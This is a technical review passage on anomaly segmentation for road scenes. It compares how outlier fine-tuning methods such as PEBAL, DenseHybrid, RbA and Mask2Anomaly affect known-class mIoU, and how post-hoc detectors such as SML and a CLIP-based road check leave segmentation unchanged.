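Detection improved greatly on both networks. DeepLabv3+ lost less than one point of mIoU, while DualGCNNet lost about four and gained less in AP. (The Lost and Found set here is the original test split of 1,203 images, so its scores are not comparable with the Fishyscapes results on 275 images.)

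The loss of less than a point is slightly smaller than the average across repeated runs. When Chan and colleagues repeated the DeepLabv3+ training with eight random selections of COCO images, for ten passes each, mIoU averaged 88.95% with a standard deviation of 0.41. That is 1.35 points below the original 90.30%, a larger drop than the random choice of images can explain. Detection varied more, and AP on Lost and Found averaged 72.6% with a standard deviation of 4.3.

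The starting score of 90.3% is also oddly high. Grcić and colleagues fine-tuned DeepLabv3+ with the same WideResNet38 backbone and reported a Cityscapes mIoU of 81.0%. One possible explanation is that Nvidia had trained the released weights partly on validation images. If so, the mIoU after outlier training partly measures how well the network still fits images it was trained on, and the drop could be different on new streets.

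Outlier training affected known pixels more with some outlier data than with others. Tian and colleagues argue that maximising uncertainty on outliers can make a network more uncertain about every known class. Chan and colleagues found the opposite for most pixels when they used COCO images as outliers. The typical entropy of road pixels in Lost and Found fell slightly, while that of anomalies rose sharply.

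When they used Cityscapes void pixels as outlier data, however, entropy also rose on many known pixels, and AP on Lost and Found fell by 29 points to 17%. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the void pixels. It may also have happened because some void objects, such as street lights, look like known ones. Outlier training changed the network's confidence on known pixels but hardly changed the label maps in their examples, as the idealised case would predict.

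Chan and colleagues also measured how mIoU on the known classes changes when Cityscapes validation pixels above an entropy threshold are labelled as anomalies. On a scale where 1 is the maximum entropy, thresholds of 0.3 and above changed mIoU by less than a point. At 0.2, the original DeepLabv3+ lost five points and the retrained one lost three. Retraining had lowered closed-set mIoU by about a point, but at this threshold it reduced the mIoU loss from false alarms by two points.

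### Other explanations for the loss

One common explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so the weights that come to represent anomalies may represent the known classes less well. Grcić and colleagues are somewhat sceptical of this explanation, saying that papers use it to explain away a usually negligible drop in accuracy. If it is right, smaller networks should lose more accuracy, and DualGCNNet did lose more than DeepLabv3+. But the two networks also differed in design, loss weight, learning rate and length of training.

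Other results fit the capacity explanation less well. Nayal and colleagues' network lost about 1.4 points when they fine-tuned all of it and almost nothing when they fine-tuned only its final layers. If capacity were short, one would expect adjusting more weights to help. On StreetHazards, a simulated dataset, Grcić and colleagues list a known-class mIoU of 65.0% for an ordinary network and 66.6% for one with a separate output branch trained on outliers. Other differences in training may explain the higher score, but it shows that a network can share features with an anomaly detector and still segment well.

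In the same comparison, the score is 63.3% with energy training and 61.7% with outlier exposure, which pulls outliers towards uniform probabilities. These are drops of 1.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. The two losses have the same effect on labels when they act only through the last layer, so the difference probably comes from the earlier layers or the training settings.

Known objects in the outlier images could also harm known-class predictions. If an outlier image contains a car, the outlier loss lowers the "car" logit on features that belong to real cars, which is the worst case for the dot product. Chan and colleagues therefore excluded every COCO image with an annotated object from a Cityscapes class, such as a person, car or traffic light, which left 46,751 images. This filter cannot remove cars that the COCO annotators missed. It also keeps the trees, walls and sky behind annotated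 objects, which would do similar harm if the outlier loss covered them. Chan and colleagues did not report results without the filter, so their experiments do not show how much it helped.

Tian and colleagues see different problems with training on whole outlier photographs. They argue that training becomes unstable when a photograph contains only anomalous pixels, because the outlier loss has no known pixels to contrast with them. They also argue that showing outliers without the surrounding street removes context, which can worsen the segmentation of known classes. They instead cut out objects along their outlines and paste them into Cityscapes images, so that each image contains both known and anomalous pixels.

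The argument is plausible, because a segmentation network uses a wide area around each pixel to classify it. A network could learn to recognise living rooms instead of unfamiliar objects, and then miss a sofa on a road. But Chan and colleagues measured only a small loss of known-class accuracy on DeepLabv3+, so training on whole photographs need not do much harm, at least with ten street images for each one.

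Pasting outlier objects into street scenes can still lower known-class accuracy. Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned the same layers of the same trained network with three different losses, using pasted COCO objects each time. Closed-set mIoU fell from 82.25% to 75.32% with PEBAL's loss, 80.27% with DenseHybrid's and 82.20% with their own. Some of the gap may come from tuning, because they chose the settings for the rival methods and ran PEBAL for 5,000 steps but their own loss for 2,000. Still, all three networks were trained on outliers in the same street context, and the drop in mIoU ranged from 0.05 to almost seven points. PEBAL's extra class may be part of the reason, though its energy terms changed at the same time.

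Training can also be unstable, as Blum and colleagues found with the Dirichlet loss. Instability can explain large, erratic drops in accuracy but is a poor explanation for a small drop that recurs across runs.

### More outliers, lower accuracy

If outlier training itself lowers known-class accuracy, more of it should lower accuracy further. Nayal and colleagues tested this by varying how often pasted objects appeared in training. Their method, RbA ("rejected by all"), treats a pixel as anomalous when every known class has a low score, so the outlier loss lowers the scores of all known classes on pasted objects.

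They drew 300 COCO images at the start and kept this set fixed. They then fine-tuned the network for 2,000 steps of 16 street images each, pasting an object from the set into each street image with a given probability. The table shows averages over five runs per setting. Detection scores are for Road Anomaly, a set of 60 photographs of unusual objects on roads. The row for probability zero gives the network's scores before any fine-tuning.

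| Probability of pasting an outlier | Closed-set mIoU | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.25 | 78.45 | 11.83 |
| 0.05 | 82.28 | 84.34 | 9.12 |
| 0.1 | 82.15 | 85.48 | 7.24 |
| 0.2 | 81.54 | 85.74 | 7.90 |
| 0.4 | 81.27 | 84.97 | 9.19 |

Closed-set mIoU fell with every increase from 0.05 onwards, by about one point in total. The largest drop, 0.6 points, came between 0.1 and 0.2. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.09, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance, and training reduced accuracy even though it was evidently stable.

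Detection improved at first and then got worse, with AP peaking at 0.2 and FPR95 at its best at 0.1. The evidence that AP declines above 0.2 comes from a single setting, although the 0.77-point drop is several times the variation between runs. Nayal and colleagues chose 0.1 as the best balance.

Repetition may explain the decline in detection. The program processed 32,000 street images per run, so at a probability of 0.4 it pasted about 12,800 objects, using each of the 300 COCO images about 43 times. At 0.05 it used each about five times. The network may have begun to memorise the objects at higher probabilities. Longer training had a similar effect, with AP rising from 83.2 after 1,000 steps to 85.7 after 3,000, then falling to 84.7 after 5,000.

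Pasting also hides part of the street, so a higher pasting probability leaves fewer known pixels to learn from and adds more artificial edges. To separate these effects from the outlier loss, one could paste the same objects but exclude their pixels from every loss. If mIoU still fell, the altered images would be the cause.

Changing the weight of the outlier loss is another way to vary the strength of outlier training, but Chan and colleagues give results for only one weight in each setup: 0.9 for DeepLabv3+ with COCO images, 0.25 for DualGCNNet and 0.05 for DeepLabv3+ with void pixels. These setups differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the weight. DeepLabv3+ with a weight of 0.9 lost less mIoU than DualGCNNet with 0.25, so a weight that is harmless for one network may harm another.

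In the RbA experiment, a small proportion of outliers brought most of the improvement in anomaly detection. At an outlier probability of 0.05, mIoU was no lower than before fine-tuning, and AP had risen by 5.9 points, compared with 7.3 at its peak. FPR95 had improved by 2.7 points at 0.05 and reached its full improvement of 4.6 points at 0.1, where mIoU had fallen by only 0.1 points.

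## Fine-tuning that limits the loss

Pasting fewer outliers is one way to protect accuracy on the known classes. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers also tried updating fewer of the network's weights and changing how the outlier loss acts on the class logits. The main examples are PEBAL, DenseHybrid, RbA and Mask2Anomaly. All four paste cut-out objects into street scenes and keep training on the known pixels around them.

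### An extra class with a variable penalty

PEBAL fine-tunes only the final classification block of DeepLabv3+, which has 1.3 million weights. Chan and colleagues fine-tune a whole network, which has 137.1 million weights by Tian and colleagues' count, about 100 times as many. In PEBAL, the features that reach the block don't change, so training on a pasted dog can affect how the network labels real road only through the block's weights.

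The block gains an extra output, the abstention class, for pixels that match none of the known classes. An extra class can take over known pixels, as the void classifier on Fishyscapes apparently did, so PEBAL makes abstaining costly. Written with class probabilities, the loss for a pixel of known class $y$ is

$$L = -\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_{K+1}}{a}\right)$$

The loss divides the probability on the abstention class by the penalty $a$ and adds the result to the probability of the correct class. If $a$ were 1, the abstention probability would count in full, and if $a$ is large, abstaining hardly reduces the loss.

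Earlier abstention methods used one fixed penalty, whereas PEBAL computes a separate penalty for each pixel as the square of its energy, $a = E^2$. A second loss pushes the energy of known pixels below −12 and that of outliers above −6, which correspond to penalties of 144 and 36. If the network put all of a known pixel's probability on abstention, the loss would be $\log 144$, or about 5.0, at an energy of −12 and about 3.6 at −6. Abstaining therefore adds less loss where the logits are low.

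At test time, the model assigns each pixel to one of the known classes and uses the energy as the anomaly score. Known-class pixels therefore cannot be mislabelled as abstentions when closed-set mIoU is computed.

PEBAL's fine-tuning makes 20 passes through Cityscapes at about 12 minutes each, or four hours in total. Chan and colleagues' method makes four passes at 26 minutes each by the same measurements, which takes less than two hours. PEBAL's fine-tuning is more conservative mainly because it changes fewer weights.

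Tian and colleagues report that their method lowers Cityscapes mIoU by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They also tested the parts of the loss function separately, but measured only the effect on detection. On the Lost and Found test set, AP was 70.2 with the energy loss alone, 72.7 with abstention at a fixed penalty, and 77.2 with both. It is therefore unclear whether the variable penalty helps known-class accuracy, or whether freezing the rest of the network is enough.

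PEBAL also needs little variety in its outliers. With pasted objects from 1% of COCO's object classes, AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images averaged 53.6 over six runs, compared with 57.9 when the objects came from 75% of the classes.

### A separate output for outliers

DenseHybrid uses a small extra branch instead of an abstention class. The branch reads the features just before the class logits and estimates the dataset posterior, Grcić and colleagues' term for the probability that a pixel comes from the outlier data. Because this output is separate, the known classes do not have to share their probability with it.

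The method also treats the class logits as a measure of how familiar the image looks around a pixel:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

This is an unnormalised likelihood. Turning it into a true likelihood would require dividing by a sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute. But that sum is the same for every pixel, so leaving it out does not affect the ranking. The anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \log P(\text{outlier} \mid x) - \log \hat p(x)$$

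The second part, including its minus sign, is the energy. A pixel therefore scores high when the branch classifies it as an outlier and its class logits are low.

The training loss has one part for known pixels and one for outliers, each averaged over its own pixels:

$$L = \big[-\log p_y - \log P(\text{known} \mid x)\big]_{\text{known}} + \beta\,\big[-\log P(\text{outlier} \mid x) + \log \hat p(x)\big]_{\text{outlier}}$$

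The setting $\beta$ controls how strongly the outliers affect the network. When Nayal and colleagues adapted DenseHybrid to their network, they used separate weights of 0.3 for the branch and 0.03 for the likelihood term. For a dog pixel with a 90% probability of road, a weight of 0.03 shrinks the gradient on the road logit from 0.90 to 0.027, which is less than the gradient of 0.05 for a road pixel with a 95% probability of road.

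However, averaging the loss separately over dog and street pixels works against the small weight $\beta$. If the dog covers 1% of the image, each of its pixels counts about a hundred times as much as a street pixel before multiplication by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.03$, it still counts about three times as much.

Grcić and colleagues also measured each part of the score separately on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. The branch alone had an AP of 42.9, the likelihood alone 60.5, and the two together 63.8. Most of the detection ability thus came from the likelihood, which acts directly on the class logits, where outlier training can most easily disturb the known labels. The branch can still harm known-class accuracy indirectly, since its errors change features that the classes share.

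After ten passes, DenseHybrid's DeepLabv3+ had a Cityscapes mIoU of 81.0%. Grcić and colleagues describe the effect on known classes as negligible, but they don't report the network's score before fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues give 81.8% for released DeepLabv3+ weights with the same backbone. If DenseHybrid started from those weights, fine-tuning lowered its mIoU by 0.8 points.

The comparison is clearer on the simulated StreetHazards dataset, where DenseHybrid scored 63.0% on known classes, two points below the ordinary network, while anomaly-detection AP rose from 11.6 to 30.2. The network with a separate outlier branch but no likelihood term lost no known-class accuracy. This is consistent with the likelihood term causing the drop, although the training recipes may also have differed.

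### Updating only the last layers

RbA builds on Mask2Former, a later version of the design that proposes regions and classifies each one. Mask2Former has 100 learned vectors, called object queries, that each propose one region. For each query, the model multiplies the probability that the query's region belongs to class $k$ by the degree to which a given pixel belongs to that region. The sum of these products over all queries is the pixel's score for the class, $L_k$.

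Nayal and colleagues found that, after training, a single query dominates the predictions for each class. They silenced all the other queries and measured how well the remaining one segmented its class. Most classes were nearly unaffected, so the dominant queries act much like independent yes-or-no detectors, one per class. An anomaly should then be a pixel that all of them reject, which leads to the score

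$$\mathrm{RbA}(x) = -\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$$

The sum matters most at boundaries. Suppose a pixel in the middle of the road has a score of 1 for road and 0 for everything else, and a pixel at the kerb has 0.5 for road and 0.5 for sidewalk. A detector that uses only the highest class score would flag the kerb as a possible anomaly. RbA gives the road pixel −0.76 and the kerb pixel −0.92, so the kerb counts as slightly less anomalous. A pixel that no query covers scores 0, the highest possible value.

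The outlier loss pushes pasted objects towards that value:

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ \alpha + \sum_k \tanh(L_k)\Big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 5$, the margin in the loss never takes effect, because the class scores cannot be negative and the expression in brackets is therefore always at least 5. Training keeps pushing the scores down even when every class has rejected the object, so the margin cannot be what protects the known classes.

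Updating only a few weights may better explain the limited loss of known-class accuracy. Nayal and colleagues fine-tune only the small network that turns queries into region masks and the linear layer that classifies the regions, which together contain 0.21% of the weights. Fine-tuning takes about 11 passes through the Cityscapes training set, compared with PEBAL's 20. The table shows the results of fine-tuning other parts of the network.

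| Part fine-tuned | Share of weights | Closed-set mIoU | AP, Road Anomaly | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.25 | 78.45 | 60.96 |
| Last layers | 0.21% | 82.20 | 85.42 | 70.81 |
| Transformer decoder, including last layers | 1.93% | 80.24 | 85.08 | 72.60 |
| Pixel decoder | 4.66% | 81.59 | 75.83 | 69.80 |
| Whole network | 100% | 80.81 | 76.00 | 73.88 |

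Fine-tuning the transformer decoder, which refines the queries, lowered mIoU by 2.0 points, compared with 0.7 for the pixel decoder, which produces the pixel features, and 1.4 for the whole network. The transformer decoder has less than half as many weights as the pixel decoder, so the number of weights does not explain the losses by itself. Changing the queries may be riskier because each class depends heavily on one query.

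On Road Anomaly, the smallest update was best for both tasks. Fine-tuning the pixel decoder or the whole network made detection worse than no fine-tuning. Those networks may have adapted to pasted objects on Cityscapes streets, which look quite different from the Road Anomaly photographs. On Fishyscapes, whose images are closer to Cityscapes, updating the whole network instead of the last layers raised AP by another 3.1 points but lowered mIoU by another 1.4.

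Nayal and colleagues do not describe tuning the learning rate for each part of the network. A lower rate might have reduced the loss of known-class accuracy when more of the network was trainable.

### A contrastive loss on masks

Mask2Anomaly changes Mask2Former's architecture before any outlier training. In Mask2Former, each query gathers information only from pixels inside the region it currently predicts, so an anomaly in the background could go unnoticed. In *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) added a second attention step over the pixels outside that region. They trained this network for 90,000 steps with a frozen ResNet-50 backbone, then fine-tuned it on outliers for 4,000 steps at a tenth of the learning rate.

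The outlier loss is contrastive, meaning that it tries to keep the scores of known and anomalous pixels apart. It uses the negative of the highest class score at each pixel,

$$\ell_N = -\max_k L_k$$

which should be near −1 on known pixels and near 0 on outliers. The published loss is $\tfrac12 \ell^2$, where $\ell$ is $\ell_N$ on known pixels and $\max(0, m - \ell_N)$ on outliers, with a margin $m$ of 0.75.

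As printed, this formula would also lower the network's confidence on known pixels, since $\ell_N^2$ is smallest when the network gives no class a high score. Replacing $\ell_N$ with the anomaly score $1 + \ell_N$ would pull known pixels towards 0 and push outliers up to 0.75, as Rai and colleagues intend, so the printed version may contain an error. If the code used the formula as printed, the ordinary loss would have had to counteract this effect on known pixels.

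That ordinary loss remains in place during fine-tuning. In *Mask2Anomaly*, an extended version of the work, Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023) add the contrastive loss to the usual losses for masks and classes, which they say they keep to preserve accuracy on the known classes.

The last component is a filter that sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network confidently predicts a background class other than road, such as building or sky. The filter reduced FPR95 on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images from 24.1 to 9.5 without changing any weights. It relies on the known-class predictions being right, though, so an anomaly that the network confidently classifies as building disappears from the anomaly map.

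In Rai and colleagues' network, a new attention step raised mIoU from the ordinary Mask2Former's 77.42% to 80.45%. Outlier training then lowered it by 1.57 points to 78.88%. Rai and colleagues stress that the finished network is still 1.46 points above Mask2Former, but this comparison hides the loss from outlier training because the attention step's gain was larger.

### Known-class accuracy before and after

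Each row of the table compares a network before and after outlier training, using results published between 2021 and 2023. Except in the last row, mIoU is measured on Cityscapes and AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images. The AP before fine-tuning comes from a simple score computed on the untuned network, such as its energy or highest logit, except for RbA, which uses its own score.

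| Method and source | Network | mIoU before | mIoU after | Change | AP before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, Tian and colleagues | DeepLabv3+, WideResNet38 | 90.3 | 89.6–90.1 | −0.2 to −0.7 | 16.1 → 58.8 |
| PEBAL, Tian and colleagues | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | 80.3 | 79.6–80.1 | −0.2 to −0.7 | 25.8 → 59.8 |
| PEBAL, adapted by Nayal and colleagues | Mask2Former, Swin-B | 82.25 | 75.32 | −6.93 | 58.5 → 62.7 |
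| DenseHybrid, adapted by Nayal and colleagues | Mask2Former, Swin-B | 82.25 | 80.27 | −1.98 | 58.5 → 36.9 |
| RbA, Nayal and colleagues | Mask2Former, Swin-B | 82.25 | 82.20 | −0.05 | 61.0 → 70.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly without its filter, Rai and colleagues | Modified Mask2Former, ResNet-50 | 80.45 | 78.88 | −1.57 | 32.4 → 69.0 |
| DenseHybrid, Grcić and colleagues | LDN-121, on StreetHazards | 65.0 | 63.0 | −2.0 | 11.6 → 30.2 |

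Tian and colleagues give the losses for PEBAL as a range in their text, so the "after" scores in the first two rows were calculated by subtraction.

Their supplement also helps explain the suspiciously high 90.3%, which was Chan and colleagues' starting score too. Nvidia validated those weights on images from Mönchengladbach, Strasbourg and Stuttgart instead of the standard Münster, Lindau and Frankfurt, so the network had presumably trained on the standard validation cities. Another set of Nvidia weights, made with the standard split, scores 81.8%. Tian and colleagues report strong detection for PEBAL on that network too, but no mIoU after fine-tuning. The ResNet101 row, which uses the standard split, is the better guide to how much mIoU PEBAL loses.

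PEBAL lost ten times as much known-class accuracy on Mask2Former as in its worst reported result on DeepLabv3+. Much of the difference probably comes from how Nayal and colleagues adapted PEBAL. They used Mask2Former's "no object" entry as the abstention class, but the network already needs that entry to discard regions.

The energy margins were also a poor fit. Mask2Former's class scores cannot be negative, so with 19 classes the energy cannot rise above $-\log 19$, or −2.94. The outlier margin was −2.5, which no pixel can reach, so the outlier part of the loss never fell to zero. A known pixel had to get below −3.5, which requires a score of about 2.7 for its class if the others are zero. A single query can contribute at most 1, so fine-tuning pushed the network away from the one-query-per-class pattern it had learned.

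The DenseHybrid row for Mask2Former needs similar caution. AP fell by more than 20 points, although the original version detects well on DeepLabv3+. These two rows show that a badly fitting outlier loss can do a lot of damage even when only the last layers can change. They are weaker evidence of how much harm PEBAL and DenseHybrid do on the networks they were designed for.

### Which losses exceed the noise

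Two networks trained in the same way rarely have exactly the same mIoU, because the order of the images and the choice of outliers are random. A small fall in mIoU in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

The standard deviation of mIoU across repeated runs was at most 0.09 points when Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers, and 0.41 when Chan and colleagues fine-tuned all of DeepLabv3+. If the variation is roughly normal, about one run in twenty lands more than two standard deviations from the average. On these figures, a fall would stand out from the variation between runs if it exceeded 0.2 points when only the last layers change, or 0.8 points when the whole network does.

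Judged by either spread, chance is unlikely to explain Mask2Anomaly's loss of 1.57 points or the two larger losses on Swin-B. It is also unlikely to explain RbA's losses of 1.4 points from fine-tuning the whole network and 2.0 points from fine-tuning the transformer decoder. Neither spread was measured on Mask2Anomaly's network, but that network's results would have to vary about twice as much as Chan and colleagues' for chance to plausibly explain the 1.57-point loss.

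PEBAL's loss of 0.2 to 0.7 points falls between the two thresholds. PEBAL updates about 1% of the network, so its variation may be closer to RbA's, in which case most of that range would be a real loss. Repeated runs would show whether it is. Tian and colleagues trained PEBAL with six random seeds but report only the detection scores.

RbA's fall of 0.05 points is well within the noise. Even the average fall of 0.1 points over five runs may be noise, and it is too small to matter much on Cityscapes as a whole. There are no repeated runs on StreetHazards to show whether DenseHybrid's two-point fall could also be noise.

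These spreads apply only to fine-tuning from a fixed set of weights. Mask2Anomaly's advantage of 1.46 points over the ordinary Mask2Former comes from comparing two separate trainings of 90,000 steps. Results probably vary more between full trainings, and Rai and colleagues don't estimate this variation. The advantage is therefore less certain than the loss of 1.57 points.

Detection scores also vary with the choice of outliers. When Rai and colleagues trained with two different random sets of 300 COCO images, Mask2Anomaly's AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found was 69.4 with one and 69.2 with the other, but DenseHybrid's was 56.9 and 48.0. Most of the gains in the table are much larger than this nine-point difference, but it would still be enough to reorder several of the methods.

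### What the averages can hide

Mask2Anomaly is the only one of the four methods with published scores for each Cityscapes class beside those of a comparison network. Compared with the ordinary Mask2Former, ten classes improved and nine got worse. The largest changes were these:

| Class | Mask2Former IoU | Mask2Anomaly IoU | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 58.7 | 79.6 | +20.9 |
| Wall | 46.1 | 53.9 | +7.8 |
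| Motorcycle | 62.7 | 70.1 | +7.4 |
| Traffic sign | 82.2 | 88.1 | +5.9 |
| Bus | 77.0 | 80.3 | +3.3 |
| Train | 79.9 | 77.1 | −2.8 |
| Bicycle | 80.0 | 77.1 | −2.9 |
| Rider | 69.3 | 62.7 | −6.6 |

Trucks alone account for 1.1 points of the 1.46-point rise in the average. The mean of the other 18 classes rose by only 0.4 points. "Person" also fell, by 0.8 points, so the network with the higher average is worse at segmenting pedestrians, riders and bicycles, which is a doubtful trade-off for a vehicle.

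The two networks also differ in their attention step, so the comparison does not show that outlier training lowered accuracy on the rider class. Isolating the effect of outlier training would require class-by-class scores for the modified network before that training, which are missing. Some of the differences in class scores could also be due to chance, particularly for classes with few examples.

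The other methods' averages could hide similar changes. With 19 classes, PEBAL's average loss of 0.7 points could come from a 13-point loss in a single class, and RbA's 0.05 from a loss of about one point. The losses could be larger still if other classes improved. In RbA, when Nayal and colleagues silenced all but one query per class, the scores that dropped were those of rare classes such as train, truck and bus. These classes rely on several queries working together, which may make them easier to disturb.

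A method can also lose more accuracy on less familiar streets than on Cityscapes, as entropy maximisation did on Fishyscapes. This is plausibly because the correct class leads by a smaller margin on unfamiliar images, so the same small shift in the logits changes more labels. RbA's tiny loss on Cityscapes could also be larger on unfamiliar streets, although its frozen features may limit the increase.

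The methods' detection results on unfamiliar streets do not answer this question because they include no scores for the known classes. DenseHybrid's detection and known-class results also come from different networks. Its AP of 78.0 and 87.1 on the two main SegmentMeIfYouCan test sets comes from LDN-121, which Grcić and colleagues fine-tuned on Cityscapes and two more varied street datasets, Vistas and WildDash 2. Its mIoU of 81.0% comes from a DeepLabv3+ fine-tuned on Cityscapes alone. Measuring known-class accuracy under these conditions would require no further training, only testing each network on labelled images of fog or foreign streets, both before and after fine-tuning.

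## Detectors that leave the segmentation network unchanged

Post-hoc detectors avoid the risk of fine-tuning because they compute the anomaly score from an already trained segmentation network. Some need only simple arithmetic on the logits, while others require additional networks.

### Why closed-set mIoU cannot fall

Write $z_c(x;\theta)$ for the logit of class $c$ at pixel $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The pixel's label is

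$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c z_c(x;\theta)$$

Closed-set mIoU depends only on the predicted and correct labels. If a detector changes neither the network's weights nor the rule that assigns each pixel the class with the largest logit, every pixel keeps its label. The mIoU and the IoU of each class therefore stay the same on any set of images. A fine-tuned network, by contrast, may keep roughly the same mIoU on Cityscapes and still have become worse at segmenting cyclists or foggy scenes.

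Freezing the trained weights does not always keep a network's labels unchanged. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store running averages of the features they process. If those averages keep updating while an added module trains on pasted objects, the labels can change. If the module produces a second, altered set of logits, the labels must still come from the original set.

In *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022) describe false alarms as a side effect of anomaly detection that is unrelated to segmentation accuracy. That is correct for closed-set mIoU, which would stay the same even if the detector flagged half of an ordinary road.

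### Scores from the logits

The oldest score of this kind uses the maximum softmax probability, $s = 1 - \max_c p_c$. Maximum logit instead uses $s = -\max_c z_c$, which keeps the logits' overall level, information that softmax discards. For example, the logits (4, 2, 1) and (−6, −8, −9) both give a softmax score of 0.16, but their maximum-logit scores are −4 and 6.

Classes differ in how high their logits usually are, so one threshold may suit road and not poles. Standardized max logits (SML) corrects for this:

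$$s = -\frac{\max_c z_c - \mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

Here $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the largest logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to class $\hat y$. Suppose the largest logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for road, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for pole. A largest logit of 8 is two standard deviations below the mean for a pixel predicted as road and two above the mean for a pixel predicted as pole, but maximum logit would give both pixels the same anomaly score.

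The program has to choose the label before it standardises the logits. A pixel with logits of 11 for road and 8 for pole gets the label "road". Standardising both logits first, using the same class means and standard deviations, would turn them into −0.5 and 2, and the label would become "pole".

None of the three scores requires training or outlier data. SML stores 38 numbers, two per class, computed from the Cityscapes training images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists the following results, in percent, on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images and on Road Anomaly.

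| Score | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.0 | 45.6 | 20.6 | 68.4 |
| Maximum logit | 18.8 | 38.1 | 24.4 | 64.9 |
| Standardized max logits | 36.6 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 49.7 |

Each refinement helps here, but SML does not outperform maximum softmax probability on every dataset. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists an AP of 46.8 for SML on the RoadAnomaly21 test set, compared with 28.0 for maximum softmax probability. On RoadObstacle21, a set of small road hazards photographed partly at night or in bad weather, SML scores only 3.4, compared with 15.7 for maximum softmax probability. SML's class means and deviations come from daytime streets in Cityscapes, so an unfamiliar road surface with lower logits may look anomalous across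 its whole width.

### Distance from the training features

A detector can also use the feature vector $h$ that the network computes for each part of the image. Nearest-neighbour density stores the features of the training images and uses the distance from $h$ to the closest stored features as the anomaly score.

The store can become very large. If a network produces one vector of 256 numbers for every block of 16 by 16 pixels, each Cityscapes image yields 8,192 vectors. The 2,975 training images together yield about 24 million vectors, which take up about 25 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Keeping only a sample of the vectors saves memory but can leave too few from rare known objects, making those objects look anomalous.

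A normalising flow replaces the store with a small network of fixed size. The flow is an invertible function $f$ that learns to turn training features into samples from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of a new feature is then

$$\log p(h) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(f(h);\,0,\,I\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

The first term is high when $f(h)$ is in a high-density region of the Gaussian, and the second corrects for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $h$. Features with low density count as anomalous. Training uses features from known-class images and changes only the flow's weights, so the segmentation network still produces exactly the same labels.

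Density measures how common a feature is in the training data, not whether the object belongs to a known class. Trains are a known class in Cityscapes but rarely appear, and a wet road at night can have rare features even though it is road. On Fishyscapes, embedding density did best on pasted objects and poorly on real ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which compares a feature with the average and spread of each class, has a related weakness. In the validation results of Liu and colleagues, its FPR95 is 11.2 on Lost and Found but 86.4 on the ten RoadAnomaly21 images, where a threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels also flags most of the ordinary street.

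### Scores from region masks

Maskomaly detects anomalies using the output of an unmodified Mask2Former. Like RbA, it treats regions that no high-confidence query covers as likely anomalies.

According to Yan and Elger, Maskomaly combines two maps. The rejection map starts at 1 everywhere, and each query with a confidence above 0.7 in some known class lowers it:

$$S_r(x) = \min_i\big(1 - m_i(x)\,p_i\big)$$

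In this formula, $m_i(x)$ is the degree to which pixel $x$ belongs to the region of query $i$, and $p_i$ is the query's highest class probability. A second map, $S_a$, is high where any of four queries (31, 32, 49 and 83) responds. The anomaly score is $0.6\,S_r + 0.4\,S_a$. If a road query with confidence 0.98 covers a pixel to a degree of 0.95, and none of the four queries responds there, the score is about 0.04. If no confident query covers a pixel, but one of the four covers it with a product of 0.5, the score is 0.8.

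The anomaly maps don't change the predicted labels, and they require no training. But identifying the four queries that respond to anomalies presumably requires images that contain anomalies. The query numbers are also specific to one set of weights, so a network retrained from a new random start would probably need a new search.

Yan and Elger's method, published in July 2026, adds a check of the road surface. Query 20 in their network consistently covers the road. The program outlines the region this query predicts, fills in the outline, and treats any gap in the original region as a possible obstacle. It crops each gap from the photograph and passes the crop to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs that measures how well a picture fits a written description. CLIP compares the crop with 19 descriptions of the known classes, such as a normal car on the road. If its confidence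 in any description is above 0.8, the program dismisses the gap as a known object. Otherwise, the program sets the anomaly score there to 0.99.

CLIP's confidences sum to one over the descriptions it receives. If these cover only the 19 known classes, CLIP must divide its confidence for a crate among those classes, a limitation that segmentation networks share. Yan and Elger therefore also tried adding broad descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road". On the Lost and Found validation images, AP rose from 67.4 to 75.0, while FPR95 stayed at 11.2. The extra descriptions can only affect the cropped gaps, so the hardest anomalous pixels probably lay outside those gaps.

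| Method | Network | Lost and Found AP / FPR95 | Static AP / FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maskomaly | Unchanged | 17.2 / 35.7 | 53.1 / 40.9 | 73.2 / 28.9 |
| Road-aware method with CLIP | Unchanged | 75.0 / 11.2 | 65.4 / 31.6 | 75.6 / 28.9 |
| PEBAL | Fine-tuned | 58.8 / 4.8 | 92.1 / 1.5 | 45.1 / 44.6 |
| RbA | Fine-tuned | 70.8 / 6.3 | 75.5 / 3.5 | 85.4 / 6.9 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Fine-tuned | 69.4 / 9.5 | 95.2 / 0.8 | 79.7 / 13.5 |

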